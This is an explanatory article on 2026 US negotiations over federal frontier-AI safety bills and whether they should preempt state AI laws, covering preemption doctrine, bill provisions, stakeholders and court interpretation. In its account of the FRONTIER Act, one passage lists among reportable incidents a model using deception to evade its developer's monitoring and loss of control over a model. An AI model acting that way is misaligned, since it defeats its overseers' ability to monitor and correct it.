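# Bargaining over AI safety legislation in the United States, and whether to accept federal preemption

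## The bargain and the parties to it

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can pass laws on artificial intelligence. Congress has not passed a comprehensive one, and several states have passed their own laws. In 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a national safety law for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. In June they published a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), and in July they introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. In exchange for national rules, both versions would require states to give up part of their power to regulate those companies. When federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it preemption.

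The offer matters most to safety advocates, the groups and people whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the GAAIA draft covered such risk where it was foreseeable that more than 50 people would be killed or seriously injured, or that property damage would exceed $1 billion, because a model helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducted a cyberattack or took harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Advocates who accept the offer get federal rules on that risk for every leading developer in the country, but if the rules prove weak, or a later administration neglects them, the states can't step in on the preempted subjects. Advocates who refuse keep the states free to act, but risk Congress passing nothing, or overriding the states later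 and offering less.

### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes the ways a federal statute can displace a state one. In express preemption, the statute specifies which state laws it overrides. In field preemption, courts infer that Congress left the states no room because federal regulation is so pervasive or the federal interest so dominant, as in nuclear safety. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The Supreme Court has treated obeying both laws as impossible even where a company could have avoided a violation by taking its product off the market.

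The AI bills rely on express preemption clauses, so most of the bargaining is over their wording. But even a narrow clause does not guarantee that the state laws outside it will survive. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced state injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. Negotiators therefore add savings clauses, which list the state laws a federal law does not override, but courts have to interpret those too. Courts have traditionally presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health and safety. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 suggested that it does not apply to express clauses at all. Lower courts disagree about the effect of that decision, so drafters of an AI bill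 cannot count on a judge to resolve a vague phrase in the states' favour.

### Ceilings, floors, matched clauses and moratoriums

Ceiling preemption is a federal rule that states may not exceed. For example, Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred state labelling rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*).

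Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. As an example, ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, cites the Clean Water Act, which lets states set pollution standards that are stricter than the federal ones but not weaker.

One-for-one preemption applies only to subjects on which the federal law sets duties. The FRONTIER Act as introduced takes this approach: it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and it sets federal duties in each of those areas. It is also a ceiling, because states could not go further in those areas. "One-for-one" describes which subjects a clause covers, while "ceiling" and "floor" describe whether states may go further on them, so a one-for-one bill can be either a ceiling or a floor.

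A moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, with little or no federal law in their place. The main example is the ten-year version that reached the Senate in 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that it was historically unusual, because Congress has typically replaced the state laws it removed with a federal rule. They add that it was legally doubtful, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

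Any of these can include a sunset, a date on which the provision expires unless Congress renews it. GAAIA's preemption clause had a sunset three years after enactment.

### What a frontier AI bill contains

"Frontier" models are the most capable ones, and the bills identify them by the amount of computing used to train them, usually more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which most bills define as companies that have trained such a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. That test would capture OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The FRONTIER Act sorts companies by AI spending as well as revenue.

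Nearly every such bill starts with a safety framework that the company must publish. The company writes down what level of danger it considers unacceptable, how it tests for that danger, how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must then follow the framework or face fines. Each new release also comes with a model report covering the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

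Incident reporting is a duty to report serious safety failures to a government body by a deadline. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of GAAIA from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

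In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a company's safety practices. The auditor can assess whether the developer followed its own safety framework, or whether the framework was good enough to begin with. A company can comply fully with a weak framework, so the two assessments can reach different conclusions. Under GAAIA, licensed auditors called independent verification organizations would have made both.

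GAAIA included whistleblower protection, which bars a company from punishing staff who report violations. The FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report a breach, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

Liability rules decide who pays after harm has happened, and they are often proposed in separate bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists two bills that would create rights to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. One is from Trahan, and the other is from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat.

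The strongest and rarest component is the power to block a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes emergency orders that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk to issue a final order, which would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

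### Why neither party can legislate alone

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote. Budget bills under a procedure called reconciliation need only a simple majority. The moratorium's backers tried that route in 2025, but the Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1. Outside reconciliation, preemption needs votes from both parties. Jung (2026) made this point in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* while Republicans still controlled both chambers and the White House.

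The November 2026 midterm elections changed the parties' bargaining positions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats at at least 259 of 435 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Londono (2026), who argues for light regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, stresses that the president can also veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House. Until January 2029, then, a federal AI safety law needs either Donald Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

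### What each party wants

Safety advocates want binding duties on developers, but they disagree about what those duties are worth. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought it was meaningfully better than GAAIA but still had important issues. Both remarks appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise that Rep. Lori Trahan's office issued to promote the bill, so the sample is skewed in its favor. Even in that collection, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that its president, Brad Carson, had said of the June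 draft that tying state lawmakers' hands "would be a generational mistake".

Labour, child-safety and consumer groups have a different stake, because a law on catastrophic risk would not make up for the state laws they fear losing. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed any preemption of state authority over how companies develop or implement AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the June draft gave away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer-protection laws "for nothing in return". The FRONTIER Act exempts state laws that protect minors, which reduces what child-safety groups would lose but gives them nothing new.

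State legislators want to keep their jurisdiction, though some would share it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington and keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. But he objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". State attorneys general also have reason to resist, because they enforce state law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the White House's 2025 order against state AI laws. In return for preemption, the Obernolte–Trahan bills would let attorneys general who opt in receive incident reports and enforce parts of the federal law.

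AI developers take different positions on regulation. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But xAI, Elon Musk's company, sued over Colorado's AI Act, a law on discrimination by automated systems. Developers' interests also vary with size. A company that already has to publish a safety framework in California loses little by publishing the same one nationally, while a smaller firm may care more about state rules on the products it builds with other companies' models.

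The trade associations are more united on preemption than the developers are on safety rules. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed GAAIA. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says his members want one harmonised standard, not preemption "for its own sake". The industry calls the alternative, in which many states have differing AI laws, a patchwork.

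The White House wants a single, light federal standard for AI. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of this is a statute. EPIC argues that the president has no power to cancel state law by himself.

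Both parties in Congress are divided. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, wants a national standard so that the country does not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Hawley, also a Republican, is sponsoring legislation that would create new grounds to sue AI companies. Among Democrats, Trahan negotiated the draft, but the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further, with a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

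### Terms of the bargaining

GAAIA worked as an opening demand. It would have preempted every state law specifically aimed at the development of AI models, and its sponsors asked for comments. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan made a large concession by cutting the preempted area down to the three subjects in the FRONTIER Act.

A party's fallback is what it expects to get without a deal, so it should accept nothing worse. A deal is possible only if some package beats the fallback of everyone whose vote or signature it needs. For a safety advocate, the fallback is whatever the states would enact and the courts uphold without a federal law, plus the chance of a better federal offer later. Developers face the same prospect, but as the companies those laws would regulate. Because a fallback is an expectation, events can change it quickly. Sixteen days after the midterms, Trahan published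 an outline that replaced the FRONTIER Act's clause with floor preemption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The timing is consistent with her thinking that her side can now wait for a better deal, but doesn't prove it.

### Chronology

- 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from AI models.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate removes the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill.
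- Late 2025: An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill fails, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365; a White House legislative framework follows on 20 March 2026.
- September 2025 to July 2026: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) adopt frontier safety laws.
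- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release GAAIA.
- 23 July 2026: They introduce the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes her floor-preemption outline.
- 1 December 2026: Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, as Lau and colleagues relay from Politico.

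## What the federal bills would give and what they would take from the states

The ten-year moratorium that the Senate struck from the 2025 budget bill would have taken the most from the states and given them the least in return. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have preempted every state AI law that was not generally applicable and put "essentially nothing" in their place. A generally applicable law, such as a ban on fraud, covers AI companies only because it covers everyone. The texts that Obernolte and Trahan wrote in 2026 would impose federal duties on developers and preempt less state law. Their terms changed considerably between June and November, not always in the states' favour.

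### The June draft

GAAIA ran to 269 pages, many of them on schools, labour-market data and cybersecurity. Its provisions on frontier models would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports and to report serious incidents. Every six months, developers would have to hire a licensed auditor with full access to their records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast, and each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day. CAISI would leave its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and become a regulator. The bill would authorize $100 million a year for it, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

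California, New York and Illinois already require much of this, and GAAIA's transparency section copies parts of California's SB 53 almost word for word. In Bullock's view, the draft added the power to write detailed rules. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in little detail, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. GAAIA would have let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of such documents. Illinois requires audits, but its statute gives no agency explicit power to make rules for them, and the companies pay their own auditors. Bullock expects those auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under GAAIA, CAISI would have licensed auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoked licences.

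He also found two gaps in the draft. It protected whistleblowers only when they reported a breach of federal law, so it would not have protected an employee who warned of a grave but legal danger. State law in California and elsewhere already covers reports of federal violations. The draft also had no clear penalty for ignoring an audit's findings, so a developer could hire the auditor, open its records and then disregard a damning report.

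In exchange, section 121 would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Trahan told Hendrix that this clause would expire in December 2029 if the bill passed in 2026, and that she wanted the deadline to force Congress to negotiate again. Broadband Breakfast reported that the transparency and audit duties would also lapse after three years. If so, and if Congress did nothing in 2029, states would have regained their power and developers would have been freed from the federal rules at the same time.

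### The July bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals only with frontier models and places more duties on larger companies. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. Such incidents include the theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model using deception to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

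A developer counts as "large" once it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside firm each year to check its compliance. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed auditor to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

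| | GAAIA, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Audits | Licensed auditor every six months | Compliance audit every year; for the largest companies, also a licensed auditor's report at least every six months |
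| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Top civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, and $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Federal overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no sum authorized |
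| State power removed | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | New duties on developers in three subject areas |
| Sunset | Three years | None |

The bill defines safety measures as adequate if they leave a model's anticipated benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Auditors would have wide latitude in applying this test to a model with large commercial benefits and a small chance of causing mass casualties.

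Bullock's complaint about ignored audits is still partly valid, because the section on auditors does not itself order the developer to make the recommended fixes. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Within 14 days of receiving a report, the developer must tell the auditor how it will respond. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer must forward that opinion to the Commerce Department. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. A provisional suspension can last 45 days before the Secretary makes a full finding, and anyone who wilfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison.

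Developers would also gain from the suspension power, because it would become the only legal means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government might have had to give written reasons and hold a hearing on request, depending on the ground it claimed. The Under Secretary may also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which could release some companies from the law, but may not lower them to cover smaller ones.

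### Section 9(b) and its savings clauses

Section 9(b) would forbid states and localities to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas. These are the disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting to government. The savings clauses then preserve state power over four kinds of law:

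- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules on the use or deployment of AI systems, including consumer-protection, civil-rights, contract, criminal and privacy law, so long as they place no substantive duties on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release";
- laws specifically about protecting minors from harms that arise from the use of AI systems;
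- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The bill does not define "new", though it could do so in one line. A court could take the word to mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, or duties that a state enacts after the federal law, in which case California's SB 53 would survive. The sponsors plainly intended otherwise, since the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The bill also bars states from enforcing requirements as well as adopting them, which suggests that the clause covers existing laws.

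The federal requirements closely but imperfectly match the powers that states would lose. The preempted area of incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not it is a frontier model, while the federal reporting duties apply only to frontier models and a short list of grave events. A state could therefore lose the power to require reports of dangerous failures in smaller models, even though federal law would not require them. The preempted area of audits also includes any duty to obtain certification, registration or "other approval" before training or releasing a model, where the duty relates to catastrophic risk. States could not license frontier models, and the federal bill creates a registry but no licence.

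The clause covers rules about disclosure, audits and reporting, so it appears to leave states able to pass other laws, such as those making developers pay for catastrophic harm, setting minimum security for model weights or protecting whistleblowers. Developers could still argue that such a law obstructed the federal scheme, as Honda successfully did in *Geier*, a case about car safety.

The section on auditors would also override state law by making licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they had assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury, in which the victim must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Bullock had written that under Illinois's law only the uncertain prospect of liability after a disaster would discourage developers from hiring auditors who approve everything. That deterrent would remain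 under the FRONTIER Act because the immunity does not cover developers, and a careless auditor could also lose its licence.

The July text of the bill contains no sunset, so the states would lose authority over these subjects until Congress changed the law. Keith reported that Fiefia objected in December to a three-year preemption provision in the bill, but the three-year term comes from GAAIA. Preemption would also begin before the federal replacements were ready, because Section 9(b) has no delayed start. Safety frameworks and compliance audits would become mandatory a year after enactment at the earliest, and the largest companies would have a year from the licensing of the first available auditor to hire one. For at least the first year after enactment, California could not enforce its framework rules and no federal ones would apply.

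### The November outline and the Blackburn draft

Trahan's outline of 19 November covers the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act but sets a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so stricter state laws would survive. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face new disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people.

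Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, and Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December. For the July bill, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two House committees on the day they introduced it. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors must introduce it again.

In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who forced the 99–1 vote against the moratorium, has a draft that would preempt only state laws that conflict with it. Alan Butler, the executive director of EPIC, supports a similar approach, and told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. A floor requires someone to judge whether a state law is stronger or weaker than the federal one, while a conflict clause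 only requires a court to decide whether the two clash. A weaker state law could then stay on the books harmlessly, because companies would have to meet the federal standard anyway.

### What "specifically regulating" model development means

Lawyers still disagree about how many state laws GAAIA's clause would have overridden. On a facial reading, a judge asks whether the text of the state law names and regulates model development. On a functional reading, the judge looks at what the law makes companies do, and the clause overrides the law if its effect is to regulate development. A state can avoid being overridden on a facial reading by writing its law about products, but careful drafting gives it much less protection on a functional reading.

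The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject, which Bullock reads as a facial test. At the other extreme, statutes with the phrase "relating to" override any state law connected to their subject. He places "specifically regulating" between the two. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase, so judges would have no direct precedent. He expects them to choose the functional reading because they have done so under comparable statutes on energy efficiency, air pollution, meat and aviation.

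Bullock's main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2012. California had told slaughterhouses how to treat animals that could not walk and had banned them from selling the meat. (Bullock describes the case, not quite accurately, as one about inhumanely raised pigs.) A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules on slaughterhouse operations. California argued that a ban on sales was not a rule about operations. The Court disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and states could otherwise impose any rule they liked by framing it as a ban on sales. Similarly, a ban on selling a badly trained AI model may amount to an order to train it differently. But the meat statute's preemption clause was broader than GAAIA's, as Bullock concedes, and California had aimed its law at the businesses that the federal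 statute covered.

Applying the functional reading to GAAIA, Bullock concludes that it would almost certainly override several laws besides the three frontier safety laws:

- Texas's TRAIGA, which bans developing AI systems for purposes such as producing child sexual abuse material;
- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data;
- Colorado's SB 189, which regulates automated decisions about people;
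- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making.

He put the many state laws on chatbot child safety, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, in the uncertain group. But he was mostly concerned about laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, and he judged the draft harmful on balance unless its sponsors narrowed the clause.

A reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, says Bullock repeatedly drops the word "model". GAAIA defines a model as a set of learned weights, separate from the products built on it. Its savings clause protects state laws on the deployment, offering or use of "any artificial intelligence system, product, or service" that incorporates a model. On this reading, Texas and Colorado mostly regulate systems, and their laws mostly survive. Texas's TRAIGA bars civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. The Idaho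 law places its duties on whoever offers a chatbot to the public, and exempts a model's developer from liability for another company's violations.

The reply is persuasive on Colorado and Idaho, because the savings clause describes those laws closely. It also points out that "specifically" would be an odd word for a law that affects training only as a side effect. But the sponsors' own documents contradict some commentators who went further and claimed that GAAIA would preempt only the three frontier safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office had also listed AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI content, among the laws the draft would override. According to the reply itself, parts of AB 2013 and one of the California privacy regulations probably fall within the clause. "Development"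 in GAAIA also includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which many companies do to models they did not build. The clause could therefore protect far more companies than the few that train frontier models from scratch.

The uncertainty itself would also hurt states. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against GAAIA's clause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court to strike down state measures. A company could benefit from such a case even if it lost, because a judge may suspend the state law until the case is decided.

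### One chatbot law under each clause

A state might forbid companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If filters, age checks and instructions to the model all proved unreliable, a company could comply only by changing how it trains the model. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that operators can meet the existing Idaho law without changing training, so this case is harder than any in the current dispute. It could arise if states raise their standards.

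The 2025 moratorium, as Bullock describes it, would have suspended the law for ten years. The law is about AI and not generally applicable, so the question of training would never have come up.

Under GAAIA the answer depends on whether the judge looks at the law's wording or its effect. The wording regulates the offering of a product, which the savings clause protects. But a judge who looks at the effect could treat the law as an order to retrain the model, and *National Meat* gives the company a respectable argument that the state cannot disguise a training rule as a sales rule. The state's best reply is that the savings clause covers laws on "offering" a product and contains no exception for laws that affect training. That argument looks stronger than the company's, but the state would have to win it in court. If the legislature had instead required developers to train their models to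 refuse such conversations, the law would almost certainly be unenforceable until the preemption clause expired.

The FRONTIER Act leaves much less doubt about the chatbot law. Section 9(b) does not cover it, because the law requires no disclosure about catastrophic risk, no audit and no incident report. Even if a judge read Section 9(b) more broadly, the savings clause for minors would protect the law, and that clause has no exception for rules that affect training. The bill's wording matters more when a state law covers several subjects. Utah's failed HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents to the state and, for popular chatbots that children could be expected to reach, publish a child-protection plan. Section 9(b) would block the first two duties, at least for catastrophic risk, but not the third.

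A version of the chatbot law that protected adults would be less secure. The savings clause for minors would not apply, and the clause for rules on use and deployment does not protect requirements for how developers train models. Strictly, the law would not need a savings clause, because it does not address any of the three subjects that Section 9(b) covers. But a company could argue that the exception for use and deployment shows Congress did not want states to regulate training at all. If the state also required developers to report serious self-harm cases among adults, that requirement might well be preempted, because it could count as incident reporting about an AI model.

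Trahan's floor should not preempt the state law for minors if the final text keeps the FRONTIER Act's three subjects and its savings clauses. Under Blackburn's approach, the state law would stand unless a company could not obey both it and federal law, or the state law obstructed a federal aim. Expensive retraining would not by itself meet either condition.

### Who decides whether a state law is "more protective"

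A federal floor preserves a state law only if someone finds that it protects people better than the federal law does. Before the December panel, Broadband Breakfast listed open questions about Trahan's proposal, including who would make that finding. If Congress doesn't name anyone, the courts will decide, usually when a developer sues to block a state law or raises preemption as a defence against enforcement.

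Judges will easily see which law protects more when both use the same measure, since a 24-hour reporting deadline protects more than a 72-hour one. But HB 286 gave developers 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, and gave whistleblowers a right to sue, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. A judge who compared the two laws as wholes would have to weigh slower reporting against stronger whistleblower protection, and two judges could easily disagree. A judge who compared them provision by provision would strike the reporting deadline and keep the right to sue. That is more predictable, but companies would face a different mix of state and federal duties in each state, which the trade associations want to end.

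Sometimes it is unclear whether a state rule is more protective than federal law. A state might require developers to publish more about their safeguards than federal law does. The state would call that more protective because outsiders could check the company's work, while the developer could answer that the details would help attackers and make the public less safe. Developers could support that argument by citing the FRONTIER Act, which lets companies redact information about risk-prevention mechanisms.

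Congress could let a federal agency decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal floor, which would be faster and more consistent than scattered lawsuits. Until January 2029 that agency would answer to Trump, whose Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. An agency that took this view could turn the floor into nearly a ceiling by ruling that few state laws were more protective. Congress could limit that risk by telling judges to compare laws provision by provision and requiring whoever challenges a state law to prove that it protects people less than the federal law does.

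## The case for one national rule

Some people want Congress to override state AI laws whether or not it also passes a safety law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium on state AI rules in 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). In January 2026 a coalition of groups asked Congress to suspend some state AI laws for a limited period "while a durable national framework is developed" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Their reasons are partly about who should make decisions on AI and partly about cost, and the reasons about who should decide are stronger.

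### A model sold in every state

A developer trains a model once and sells it over the internet in all fifty states. Training a separate version for each state would be very expensive, so if one large state requires a change to the model itself, the developer will probably make that change for everyone. The strictest state then in effect legislates for the whole country. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) compare this to California's emissions rules for cars, which became a de facto national standard. They would let states regulate how people use AI, for example in job searches, but have only Congress regulate models. Castro makes a similar distinction in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He notes that states make cyclists wear helmets but don't regulate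 the design of bicycles.

This argument is in tension with the more familiar complaint about fifty different sets of rules, because if everyone follows the strictest state, companies have one standard to meet, though perhaps a bad one. Differing laws cause the most trouble when a company can't obey one without breaking another. At the December panel that Keith reported, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave the example that some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. That is a problem for a chatbot company, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve it, because its preemption clause doesn't cover age verification.

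### One state's view of risk

Ball and Rozenshtein's most fundamental objection to state rules on AI models is democratic. Such rules trade a lower chance of catastrophe against slower progress on a useful technology, and Americans disagree about the size of both. Most of the leading developers are in California, so its legislature could settle that trade-off for the whole country, although most Americans have no vote there. Ball and Rozenshtein concede that a law like California's SB 1047 would be "a good bet" for anyone convinced that catastrophe is a substantial near-term risk. But people disagree about whether the risk is that large, and the two authors think Congress should decide.

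In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended $32 billion for AI research and the enforcement of existing laws, and gave little priority to regulating models for catastrophic risk. Ball and Rozenshtein also suggested that this might be a "deliberate choice" by Congress and not mere gridlock. That reading has become harder to defend, because Congress has also declined to stop the states from acting. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against suspending state AI laws.

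The democratic argument is much stronger against SB 1047 than against the state laws that followed it. SB 1047 would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause a mass-casualty event or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that could not give that assurance might have had to withhold a model from everyone. California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents, which has little effect on users in Texas.

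Ball and Rozenshtein also doubt that states can regulate AI safety well. In 2024 California had a $60 billion budget deficit and paid its staff on state salary scales, so it would have struggled to hire people who understood frontier models. State legislators also lack access to classified intelligence, which they might need to judge how much a model would help a hostile government. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, likewise argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

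This is a good reason for the federal government to test whether models can help people build weapons. It is a weaker reason to cancel state disclosure laws, because a state official doesn't need a security clearance to check whether a company has published a safety framework. The federal government could run the tests while the states kept their disclosure rules.

### Forcing a negotiation in Congress

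Castro wants Congress to preempt state laws even before it passes its own. In his view, advocates of strict rules are "forum-shopping" by looking for the friendliest legislature and passing the most extreme version of their agenda there. If an AI model is offered nationwide, they need to win in only one state, so they have no reason to compromise in Congress, where they would have to persuade members from states that see the risks differently. Preemption would leave Congress as the only place to bargain.

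Castro is right that the option of passing state laws makes advocates less willing to compromise, but his plan to close off that option would have the same effect on the industry. A developer that prefers no rules would already have what it wanted and could let talks in Congress drag on indefinitely.

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who also favour preemption, met a version of this objection in a reply from the New York State Senate, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*. It argues that the real alternative to a patchwork of state laws is almost no lasting federal law, rather than a coherent one. Some supporters of preemption have accepted the point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus after the moratorium failed that there should be no preemption "without a corresponding national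 framework". But the coalition that wrote to Congress in January 2026 still wanted preemption first.

The New York reply also complains that Frazier and Thierer do not estimate what state regulation costs. CCIA has tried to.

### The $600 billion estimate

Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the association CCIA, calculates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035.

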